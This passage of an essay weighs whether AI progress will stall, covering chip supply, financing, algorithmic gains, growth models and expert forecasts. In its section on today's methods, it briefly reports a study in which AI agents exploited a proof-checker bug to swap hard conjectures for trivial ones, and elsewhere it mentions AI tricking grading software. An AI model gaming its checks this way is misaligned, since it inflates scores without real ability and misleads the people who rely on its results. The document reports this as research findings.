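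Builders have so far been faster than that article expected. It expected Hyperion, a Meta data centre of more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030. As of November 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) by January 2028, more than twice what any site had at the time of the forecast. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record computing power for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

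The supply of chips is a firmer constraint. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as that of the largest training runs. The leading developers have made up part of the difference by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and they have also trained for longer. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs, and considers runs of much more than a year unlikely.

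An AI company can't keep increasing its computing power faster than the world's total grows, because its share can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

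To keep quadrupling computing power every year after that, the industry would have to increase its spending about 2.7-fold a year, because better chips provide only a 1.5-fold annual gain. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's current annual economic output. That is possible only if AI has greatly accelerated economic growth by then.

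Forecasts of when growth will slow are fairly close together. OpenAI's projections and *Slowdown After 2028* both imply a date around 2028, and a comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests 2029 to 2031. Epoch AI writes on its trends page that current trends "appear set to continue through 2030", but this is hard to reconcile with its own analysis of chip shares unless AI spending accelerates.

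Chips are already scarce, and the price of renting one for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as demand for its coding assistant surged. Companies ration a product when demand exceeds supply, so these measures don't suggest that AI has stopped improving. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

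### Capital

Money could run short much more suddenly than chips or electricity. Spending on AI data centres and chips is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. It takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies that lead the construction, and they increasingly borrow to cover the rest.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a supplier invests in its own customers, so that trouble at one company quickly affects the other. The Bank warned that stress was increasingly likely to spread from one part of the financial system to another. It also noted that investors had repeatedly changed their minds about how much AI companies would earn.

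According to Bank of England figures in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), hyperscalers' AI-related bonds will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. Together with chipmakers and data-centre operators, they are borrowing more than the British government, and the Bank expects the sector to need even more in 2027. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) puts the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This includes existing debt and commitments such as leases and guarantees, so it isn't a forecast of losses.

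The Bank was assessing risks to the financial system and didn't predict that AI would stop improving. Even a severe crash might only delay progress. If annual spending on AI chips halved and stayed there, companies would be buying as much computing power as before the crash in about 1.7 years, assuming each dollar bought 1.5 times as much each year as the year before. After a 90% cut, it would take about 5.7 years. The chips they already owned would keep running in the meantime. A crash would do more lasting damage if it also bankrupted chip manufacturers or broke up research teams.

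Investors have reasons to keep paying. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and its spending was growing about fourfold a year.

### If investment stops rising

A milder possibility is that spending levels off and stays high. Effective compute would then grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold, or only 1.5-fold if algorithms stopped improving as well. The remaining case in this table, where algorithms slow down along with spending, comes from a calculation explained below:

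| | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps rising | 11.25 times | 180,000 times | 32 billion times | 2.9 years |
| Spending is flat, algorithms improve as before | 4.5 times | 1,800 times | 3.4 million times | 4.6 years |
| Spending is flat, algorithms slow down too | 2.1 times | 41 times | 1,700 times | 9.3 years |
| Hardware gains alone | 1.5 times | 7.6 times | 58 times | 17 years |

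If spending levelled off now, the total stock of computing power would still grow about 2.1-fold in the first year and 1.8-fold in the second, before settling towards 1.5-fold a year. Growth would slow gradually because companies keep their old chips when they buy new ones.

After ten years, the difference between the two flat-spending cases is a factor of about 2,000, so it matters a great deal whether algorithms keep improving without more computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they would not keep up their pace. In their model, progress on algorithms depends on how much computing power researchers have for experiments. This leads to a simple rule:

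growth of time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of computing power

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. As in the growth equation for AI research, λ measures the returns to extra research effort (in this case, experiments) and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If all three are constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of time horizons.

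The same assumption gives the 2.1-fold figure in the table. With rising spending, computing power grew 3.75-fold a year (2.5 from spending × 1.5 from hardware), or 1.9 doublings. With flat spending, it grows 1.5-fold a year, or 0.58 doublings, which is 31% of the earlier number. The yearly gain from algorithms shrinks in the same proportion, from threefold (1.6 doublings) to 1.4-fold (0.49 doublings). Multiplying 1.4 by the 1.5 from hardware gives 2.1.

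As a partial test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. Gains tapered off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because their developers hadn't given them proportionally more data. The results support a constant γ, but they don't test the more controversial assumption that algorithms depend on computing power.

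Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections. They found that AI with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI with an 80% chance would be delayed by seven years. The more reliable AI is delayed longer because it was already due later, so more of the wait falls in the period of slow growth.

Those dates already look too late, because Whitfill and colleagues started from a doubling time of seven months. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person a week. If the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months, they would be able to finish month-long tasks by mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay AI that can finish year-long tasks.

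The growth rate of time horizons has roughly doubled even though training compute has kept growing at about the same pace since 2020, which is also evidence against the rule itself. Reasoning and reinforcement learning probably produced the extra gains, which suggests that new methods can make up for some missing computing power. But these methods may have given only a one-time boost, and developing them also took a lot of computing power.

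AI systems that do research could also keep algorithms improving. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds the objection that limited computing power would prevent this unconvincing, though it calls itself a rough note. If AI can do most of the thinking in AI research, a flat budget would still pay for more thinking each year as models got cheaper to run. Effective compute therefore seems more likely to grow between 2.1-fold and 4.5-fold a year than at either extreme. That would be a large slowdown, but effective compute would still grow at least 1,700-fold in ten years.

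### Whether today's methods are enough

More effective compute would help little if the methods had stopped working. Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Sustaining Moore's law, for example, came to require 18 times as much research effort. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI systems that do research would be much easier to multiply than human researchers. A company could run 18 times as many within hours by moving chips from other work, or wait a little over a year for effective compute to grow that much. This would help only once AI can do the research, and the experiments would still take time.

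Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's basic approach won't reach AGI on its own. Developers train a model on human text, refine it and then freeze it, so it can't keep learning while in use. Many researchers are working on better memory and continual learning, and they may be able to add these to current models, much as they added reasoning. If they have to replace the approach instead, progress could level off until somebody finds an alternative, and nobody can predict when.

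A more fundamental worry is the "abstraction barrier" proposed by Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already put into words, and they may be unable to form new ones from raw experience. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model could derive general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation or the tools of calculus.

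That is probably true, but no single person in 1600 could have done it either. It took many generations of scientists running experiments. A fairer test would let a large group of AI systems run experiments and build on one another's results for the equivalent of centuries. AI has also recently proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time. The proof may combine existing ideas, so it doesn't refute the barrier, but it shows how far AI can get by combining them. If the barrier is real, AI would still advance at the pace of physical experiments.

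As AI improves, its work also gets harder to score. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

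If this happened during training, benchmark scores would rise while real ability stayed the same, so this kind of plateau would be the hardest to notice. The best way to detect it would be to compare scores with results that can't be faked, such as whether a drug works.

### How high the ceilings are

Some ceilings are too far above human ability to prevent a Singularity. Ord lists six places where self-improving AI might level off:

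- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict every chaotic system.
- **Resources.** A mind that could draw on a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one with a single star, but it would take a very long time to build.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program that could run on the same chips.
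- **Training data.** Records leave out much of what people know, especially what they never put into words.
- **The starting point.** The first AI to improve itself may have flaws that stop it early.

The human brain uses less power than an old-fashioned light bulb, so neither the nature of intelligence nor a lack of energy forces AI to stop below human level. Limits from algorithms, data or the starting point could apply at any level, including today's. Researchers might remove these limits with a new idea, so the resulting plateau could last for an unknown time without being permanent.

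### Earlier predictions of a stall

People have predicted a stall several times. In an older report, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argued that AI would have to rely less on increasing computing power and more on efficiency and specialised methods. Efficiency improved, but developers also kept increasing training compute fivefold a year.

In late 2024 and early 2025, larger pretraining runs may have been bringing smaller gains, but the rate of progress on Epoch AI's index more than doubled because reasoning models improved in a different way. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines in late 2024 declaring that scaling was dead. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model, seemed to confirm those headlines when it disappointed many users in February 2025.

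Two groups described a stall in enough detail to compare with what happened in 2026. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) included a plateau among the five scenarios in *Advanced AI*, but did not claim it was the most likely. In that scenario, shortages of data and investment nearly halt progress by late 2026. Instead, investment reached record levels, and the longest time horizon grew from about five hours to about a week within a year. The group correctly expected coding agents to become routine and AI to learn to trick the software that grades it.

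Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025), in *A Medium Scenario*, wrote that easy gains were running out and imagined a GPT-6 that improved on GPT-5 much less than GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4. The real GPT-6 Astra was a much bigger advance, judging by its jump on ARC-AGI-3. The scenario was closer to reality in having AI surpass people at tasks with a checkable answer or plentiful training data while general intelligence improved slowly. Today's models show a similar gap between their coding and their judgement.

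These forecasters often identified real obstacles but underestimated how quickly developers would get around them. Their record is a reason to doubt predictions that a weakness in current models will soon cause a plateau. It is less relevant to the prediction that progress could slow from around 2028, which depends mostly on how many chips the world can make and pay for.

### Anthropic's "trend stalls" scenario

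Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers a stall as one of three possible futures and suggests several causes. Returns to scale might diminish, and more data and computing power might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress would have to wait for a new idea. Chip factories, power grids or the connections between chips might also fail to keep up, or a sudden shock might cut the supply of chips or electricity.

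Anthropic thinks a plateau is unlikely because every ability it can measure, including less tangible ones such as code quality, has followed the same rising curve, which hasn't flattened yet. This is good evidence that no plateau had begun when Anthropic published the article, but weaker evidence about the next few years. Logistic growth looks exponential until shortly before it slows, and all of Anthropic's measurements come from a time when computing power was growing very fast. Anthropic also benefits commercially if people believe its products will keep improving, although its figures agree with those of outside groups such as METR.

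### What a plateau would leave unchanged

Even if the best AI stopped improving, today's AI would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a $1 billion workload would cost about $250,000 after six years.

Actual prices have fallen faster than this. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and another that it falls 13-fold. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the Centre for Future Generations, cites an OpenAI employee's claim of a 99% drop in 18 months, which is more than 20-fold a year. Competition explains some of these falls, but sellers can't charge less than their costs forever. Shortages can also push prices up for a while, as the rising cost of renting chips shows.

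How fast costs fell would depend on the cause of the plateau. If developers had run out of data, they could still make existing models more efficient to run. But if algorithms had stopped improving in every respect, only better chips would lower the cost, by a factor of 1.5 a year. The $1 billion workload would then still cost $88 million after six years and $17 million after ten. Software has helped a lot so far. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew only 2.6-fold.

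Cheaper AI wouldn't make everything cheaper. In computer security, for example, attackers and defenders would both use more AI as prices fell, and each would have to keep up with the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a security project called Glasswing, so many that fixing them became harder than finding them. Even if no better model ever appeared, people would still have to repair those flaws, and every year more attackers could afford to search for others.

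## Whether society could carry on as usual while AI advances

Even if AI keeps improving, most people's lives might change slowly for years, because companies, hospitals and courts take much longer to reorganise than AI laboratories take to release a new system. Figures for growth and employment in 2026 are consistent with this. But slow change now doesn't guarantee slow change later, because the economic forecasts of ordinary growth depend on people continuing to do some essential work that AI can't do. If that work runs out, growth speeds up sharply.

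### Why new technology takes decades to spread

The best-known case for gradual change is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep improving, but expect the main economic effects to take decades, because a new ability changes little until someone builds a product around it and people reorganise their work to use it.

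The argument divides progress into stages, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan has illustrated the stages with an example from programming:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing new methods | Large language models | Hardware, cost, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Unreliable results, costly real-world testing, and know-how that nobody has written down |
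| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | The time people need to learn a tool and change their habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Redesigning jobs, firms, laws and social norms |

A breakthrough at the first stage doesn't remove the limits at the later stages. AlphaZero learned superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, where better software lets them drive in more places and collect more data, but that loop has taken more than two decades because every round has to be safe on real roads.

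Adoption is especially slow where mistakes can have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as their risk of committing a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic shows why hospitals are cautious. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed.

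Even where safety matters less, organisations have to change before they benefit. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little from simply installing electric motors. Productivity rose when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, trained workers in new ways and gave them more autonomy.

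People can have access to AI long before they use it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

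In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were choosing its reasoning models on any given day, almost a year after those models came out. Even when a company gives hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, most of them may not use it.

### Whether "normal" means business as usual

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so their title does not imply that AI's effects will be small. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it, much as factory workers came to operate machines. This would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, but it would arrive slowly. Business as usual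 would continue in the sense that the pace of change would be familiar, though the world would look very different after several decades.

Some critics object to the word "normal" for this reason. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that AI able to automate most human work would be highly abnormal, however long it took. *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they won't necessarily follow the pattern of earlier technologies. This is a good objection, because AI can help redesign the work it is used for, whereas an electric motor couldn't help a factory owner plan a better factory.

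The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* traces the main disagreement to recursive self-improvement. The group expects it to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce AI so capable that arguments about what AI can't do become irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so a better technical design can't remove them. But they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

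They have since given that possibility more attention. In July 2026, Narayanan described their framework as correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, though he denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a new research organisation that will study both self-improvement and the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects. In the team's first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

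Medicine is a useful test of the dispute over external limits. Superhuman AI might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials would still take years, partly because regulators require them and partly because side effects take time to appear. Kapoor and colleagues go on to ask whether simulations or better procedures could shorten the trials. The limit can therefore be adjusted, and the pressure to do so would grow as more promising drugs awaited testing.

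Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. So far this has barely held. In Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, which covered general questions, the best bots tied with professional forecasters. If the bots take a clear lead, that will count against the claim that human experts with simple tools are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

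Harmful uses of AI may spread much faster than useful ones. As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their newsletter, an attacker can exploit a new ability without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Criminals who adopt AI quickly could therefore still attack hospitals and banks that adopt it slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that society invest in its defences, but this requires the same institutions that they describe as slow.

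### Weak links

Economists have a separate argument for gradual change. In the 1960s, William Baumol pointed out that productivity barely rises in some services; a haircut, for example, takes about as long as it did a century ago. As machines save labour elsewhere, more of the workforce ends up in services. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies this idea to AI. If production requires many tasks and none can easily replace another, the tasks that are hardest to improve limit how fast the whole economy can grow.

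Imagine an economy with one product, which takes ten tasks of one hour each. Every five years, AI makes one more task 100 times as fast, and workers move to the tasks that still need them:

| Tasks AI has sped up | Hours per unit | Output (start = 1) | Annual growth over the last five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | |
| 1 | 9.01 | 1.11 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 5.05 | 1.98 | 3.6% |
| 8 | 2.08 | 4.81 | 8.1% |
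| 9 | 1.09 | 9.17 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 100 | 61% |

For 25 years this economy grows at ordinary rates, even though by then AI is 100 times as fast as people at half of all tasks. After 45 years, the one remaining human task takes up 92% of working hours. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, but here it also determines which tasks people do and get paid for. If workers couldn't move between tasks, the first nine breakthroughs wouldn't raise output at all.

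In the final row, speeding up the last task raises output more than speeding up all the others combined. Weak links can therefore hold growth down for decades, and growth could still explode at the end.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a far more detailed version of this model to American data. Growth accelerates in their model, but output is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been otherwise, and about 19% higher in 2060. Machines do most tasks by then and are improving rapidly, but output is held back by the tasks that people still do, because people improve slowly.

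Acemoglu (2024) used a simpler method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on those tasks:

- AI could in principle affect about 20% of tasks.
- Businesses would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks.
- The average saving on each would be about 14% of its total cost.

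The result is a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year. The method is reasonable for small changes, but the result depends on the inputs, and Acemoglu chose his when AI could do much less. AI has since become far better at paid work such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If AI affected 40% of tasks and saved 30% on each, the gain would be 12% over ten years, or about 1.1% a year. An economy that had been growing at 2% would grow at about 3%, a big improvement but not an unusual rate. The calculation also leaves out new products and faster science, which might matter more than savings on existing work.

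### What happens to spending when thinking gets cheap

A third version of the argument is that whatever becomes cheap also becomes a small part of the economy. If AI makes some kinds of mental work almost free, people may spend very little on them, and further improvements will hardly affect total growth. Computing's share of spending could shrink towards zero while the rest of the economy went on as before.

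As Quiggin (2012) explains in *Singularity review repost*, this happens only if the elasticity of demand for computing is below one. This elasticity is the percentage by which people use more computing when its price falls by 1%. If it stays constant, then

total spending on computing ∝ P<sup>1–ε</sup>

where P is the price and ε is the elasticity. When ε is below 1, spending falls along with the price. When ε is above 1, people increase their use so much that they spend more in total, and computing takes over a growing share of the economy.

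Small differences in the elasticity ε have large effects on spending when prices fall as fast as AI's have. A price that falls fourfold every year for ten years ends up about a million times lower. Spending would then fall to a quarter of its original level if ε is 0.9, but quadruple if ε is 1.1. If ε were 1.5, spending would rise about a thousandfold and soon exceed the whole economy, so an elasticity that high couldn't last.

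Quiggin concluded that ordinary growth of about 3% could continue only if the elasticity stayed very close to one, a condition he called a knife-edge. If the elasticity is lower, computing eventually stops contributing to growth. If it is higher, more and more of the economy improves at the speed of computing, as communications did when its rate of technical progress jumped from 4% or 5% a year to 70% around 1990. Quiggin guessed that the elasticity was slightly above one. He didn't believe the Singularity was near, but he wouldn't rule out a period of unprecedented growth. In October 2026, he republished the review because he thought it already contained the analysis the current debate needed.

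The argument therefore supports business as usual only on one side of the knife-edge, and recent spending suggests we are on the other side. Companies are spending more on AI each year even though the price of any given ability is falling quickly. This evidence is only suggestive, because AI has also improved and people may be paying for the improvement. Some of the spending also comes from investors who expect demand that may not appear.

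### Why some models predict explosive growth

Economists who study AI's effect on growth often call growth explosive when it reaches 30% a year, which would double the economy in about two years and eight months. Davidson (2021) examined the possibility for Open Philanthropy in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. All three consider such growth plausible, though not certain, if AI can replace human labour broadly.

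Normally, a country that keeps buying machines without adding workers gets less and less from each machine, because nobody is free to operate it. If AI and robots can do all the work, every new machine comes with its own operator, and returns no longer diminish. In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate is

g = sA – δ

Here s is the share of output that people invest, A is how much a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. The economy grows about 3.3% a year if people invest a quarter of output, a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents a year, and 5% of machines wear out each year. For 30% growth at the same rates of investment and wear, each dollar's worth of machines would have to produce $1.40 a year.

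For full automation to produce explosive growth, machines must also become much more productive, or people must invest much more of what they earn. In models that predict explosive growth, the productivity gains usually come from research. More output pays for more AIs to do research, which makes machines more productive and raises output further. A similar loop may have operated for much of human history, when a richer world could feed more people and more people had more ideas. It weakened once families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore the loop, because the number of AIs can grow as fast as people can build chips.

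The two sides use compatible mathematics, and Aghion, Jones and Jones derived both slow growth and a mathematical singularity from the same family of models. The two sides disagree about whether there will still be essential tasks that neither AI nor robots can do, and how quickly those tasks will disappear. In the ten-task example, people who expect slow growth imagine five years or more between breakthroughs, while those who expect an explosion imagine AGI learning all ten tasks within five years, which would make output grow by about 150% a year.

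Some tasks may stay with humans even if they aren't difficult for AI, because parents may want a human teacher and defendants a human judge. Building mines and power lines and getting permits may also take years, however clever the designers are. But current AI's weak judgement may be a temporary limit. The case for permanently ordinary growth depends on some of these obstacles lasting, and nobody has shown that they will.

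### The limits of 2% growth

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky attacks business as usual from another direction, with his argument that 2% annual growth can't last for another 8,200 years. The sum is easy to check:

1.02<sup>8,200</sup> = 10<sup>8,200 × 0.0086</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>70</sup>

The galaxy has fewer than about 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, so if the economy kept growing at 2% a year, each atom would eventually have to support an economy several times the size of today's. Changing the assumptions makes little difference. A million more galaxies like ours would postpone the limit by about 700 years, and growth of 1% would roughly double the time available. Value can grow without using more atoms, since a better song needs no more matter than a worse one, but it is hard to believe that one atom could support several times everything people now value.

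But a century of 2% growth would make the economy only about seven times as large, so the calculation has almost no bearing on the next few decades. Even if ordinary growth were certain to end within 8,200 years, and equally likely to end in any century, the chance of it ending in this one would be about 1.2%. As Karnofsky acknowledges, growth could also end in stagnation or collapse instead of a Singularity.

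The argument is most useful as a correction to the common habit of treating current economic growth as normal. Growth of a few percent a year has lasted only a couple of centuries, which is too short a time to treat it as the natural state of human affairs. That is a reason to look at the evidence about AI without a strong presumption that business as usual will continue.

### Whether there is a middle path

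One of the ten endings in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* comes close to business as usual. After a plateau in AI progress, most people have time to adapt, and by 2029 they increasingly see AI as just another tool. Work and culture still change, as they did with the internet. The study states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even today's AI could change work and culture if widely adopted, but this is true only if business as usual means that nothing important changes.

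Some people who expect superintelligence think only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress slows, by itself or because people stop it, or superintelligence makes the world radically strange. They argue that general intelligence would replace human judgement in every field, not just speed up research. They therefore think it is a mistake to predict that AI will make cultivated meat cheap while farm lobbies keep it off the market just as they do today. They also think almost everyone would lose their job even if AI levelled off at the ability of a very talented person.

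This is a useful warning against imagining one revolutionary change while holding everything else constant, but it is more convincing about where AI could take society than about how society would get there. Even if AI can write better laws, legislators have the power to pass them until they give it up or lose it, and better AI doesn't automatically lead to either. Almost total unemployment would also require AI and robots that are cheaper than people at plumbing and nursing, and customers who would accept them.

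Narayanan and Kapoor also find it difficult to combine their view with the AI Futures Project's. They think the two rest on different accounts of how technology affects society, so a compromise might contradict itself, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. But the ten-task economy combines features of both views without contradiction, growing normally for decades and then explosively under a single rule. A middle path could therefore exist temporarily, and it could last three years or fifty.

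### What had happened by the end of 2026

In 2026, almost 90% of companies used AI but just 6% saw results, according to Gordon (2026) in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*. Gordon blames the way companies are organised, which fits the history of electrification. The 6% is only a rough figure, because such surveys depend heavily on what managers count as a result.

Software is a better test, since programmers adopted AI early and face few legal obstacles. Narayanan observes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but without the explosion of new software people had expected. The benefits to users remain unclear, and engineers still have plenty to do, though people had expected AI to make them obsolete. He expects the same in other jobs, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential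 but hard-to-define work between tasks.

This is probably the strongest recent evidence for weak links, but it covers only a few years and models that couldn't be trusted to manage a whole project. If AI learned to do the work between tasks as well, the effect would also appear first in the software industry.

Ordinary life has changed even less than office work. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life", because it has barely touched family, food, transport or entertainment. He thinks the revolution has begun but could take a century. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, likewise finds AI adoption so normal that it is boring. These are impressions rather than measurements, but few people would report them if AI were now changing life ten times as fast as the industrial revolution did.

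National statistics also looked ordinary. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy so far, citing average growth and unemployment below 5%. He noted that employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable, but he thought AI's security risks were far from normal. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

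The clearest signs of disruption are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement in the United States, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France (2026) reports in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, while total headcount hasn't noticeably changed. This would make sense if employers found it easier to leave a junior post empty than to dismiss someone.

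AI may not be the only cause of the decline in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics (2026) reports in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. A weak job market generally hurts new entrants first, so researchers need to separate that effect from AI's.

A real effect of this size could easily be invisible in national figures. If 22- to 25-year-olds make up 8% of workers, and a fifth of them are in the jobs most exposed to AI, a 19% shortfall in that group amounts to only 0.3% of total employment. Low unemployment therefore rules out mass replacement of workers so far, but it can't show that AI has had no effect on work.

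These figures also don't show whether growth will stay slow or eventually explode. In the ten-task economy, the early years look the same whether the last task is automated after 50 years or never. Better evidence would come from the work that still needs people. If companies that already use AI for nearly all their coding began to release much more software with far fewer engineers, the human bottleneck would be easing in the industry where AI has advanced furthest. Narayanan and Kapoor's account would look stronger if those companies kept hiring engineers while their AI improved.

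## How likely forecasters think slow progress is

Experts in a monthly forecasting survey mostly expect AI to matter about as much as electricity by 2040, and give about a one-in-three chance that it will matter as much as the industrial revolution or more. *AI 2027* predicts much larger effects, much sooner. Almost all forecasters in 2025 underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would grow, though some predictions about jobs proved too bold. On this evidence, a reader could reasonably give business as usual about an even chance in 2035 and a little more than a one-in-four chance in 2050, but much higher or lower figures are also defensible.

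### The expert panel and its three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The panel has 339 experts, of whom about 40% work in computer science, 35% in policy, 15% in industry and 10% in economics (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

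In the first survey, respondents compared three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030:

| Scenario | Freelance software jobs | Science | Household robots | Experts' average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half of those that take a person eight hours | AI rarely solves hard problems in a new way | Make coffee in some homes, with occasional help | 28% |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all that take up to five days | AI speeds up improvements, without revolutions | Make coffee in any American home, without help | 49% |
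| Rapid | No human freelancer can outperform AI | AI cuts years of research to months or days | Wash up anywhere in the world and fix the plumbing | 23% |

The public gave the rapid scenario 26%, slightly more than the experts did, although it expected less progress than they did on most other questions.

The institute asked forecasters what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, so these percentages are not quite probabilities. Someone certain that 30% would choose "slow" and 70% "moderate" would answer 30% for "slow", even though they saw no chance of it getting the most votes. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally gave the figures as plain probabilities, but the institute changed the wording after readers objected.

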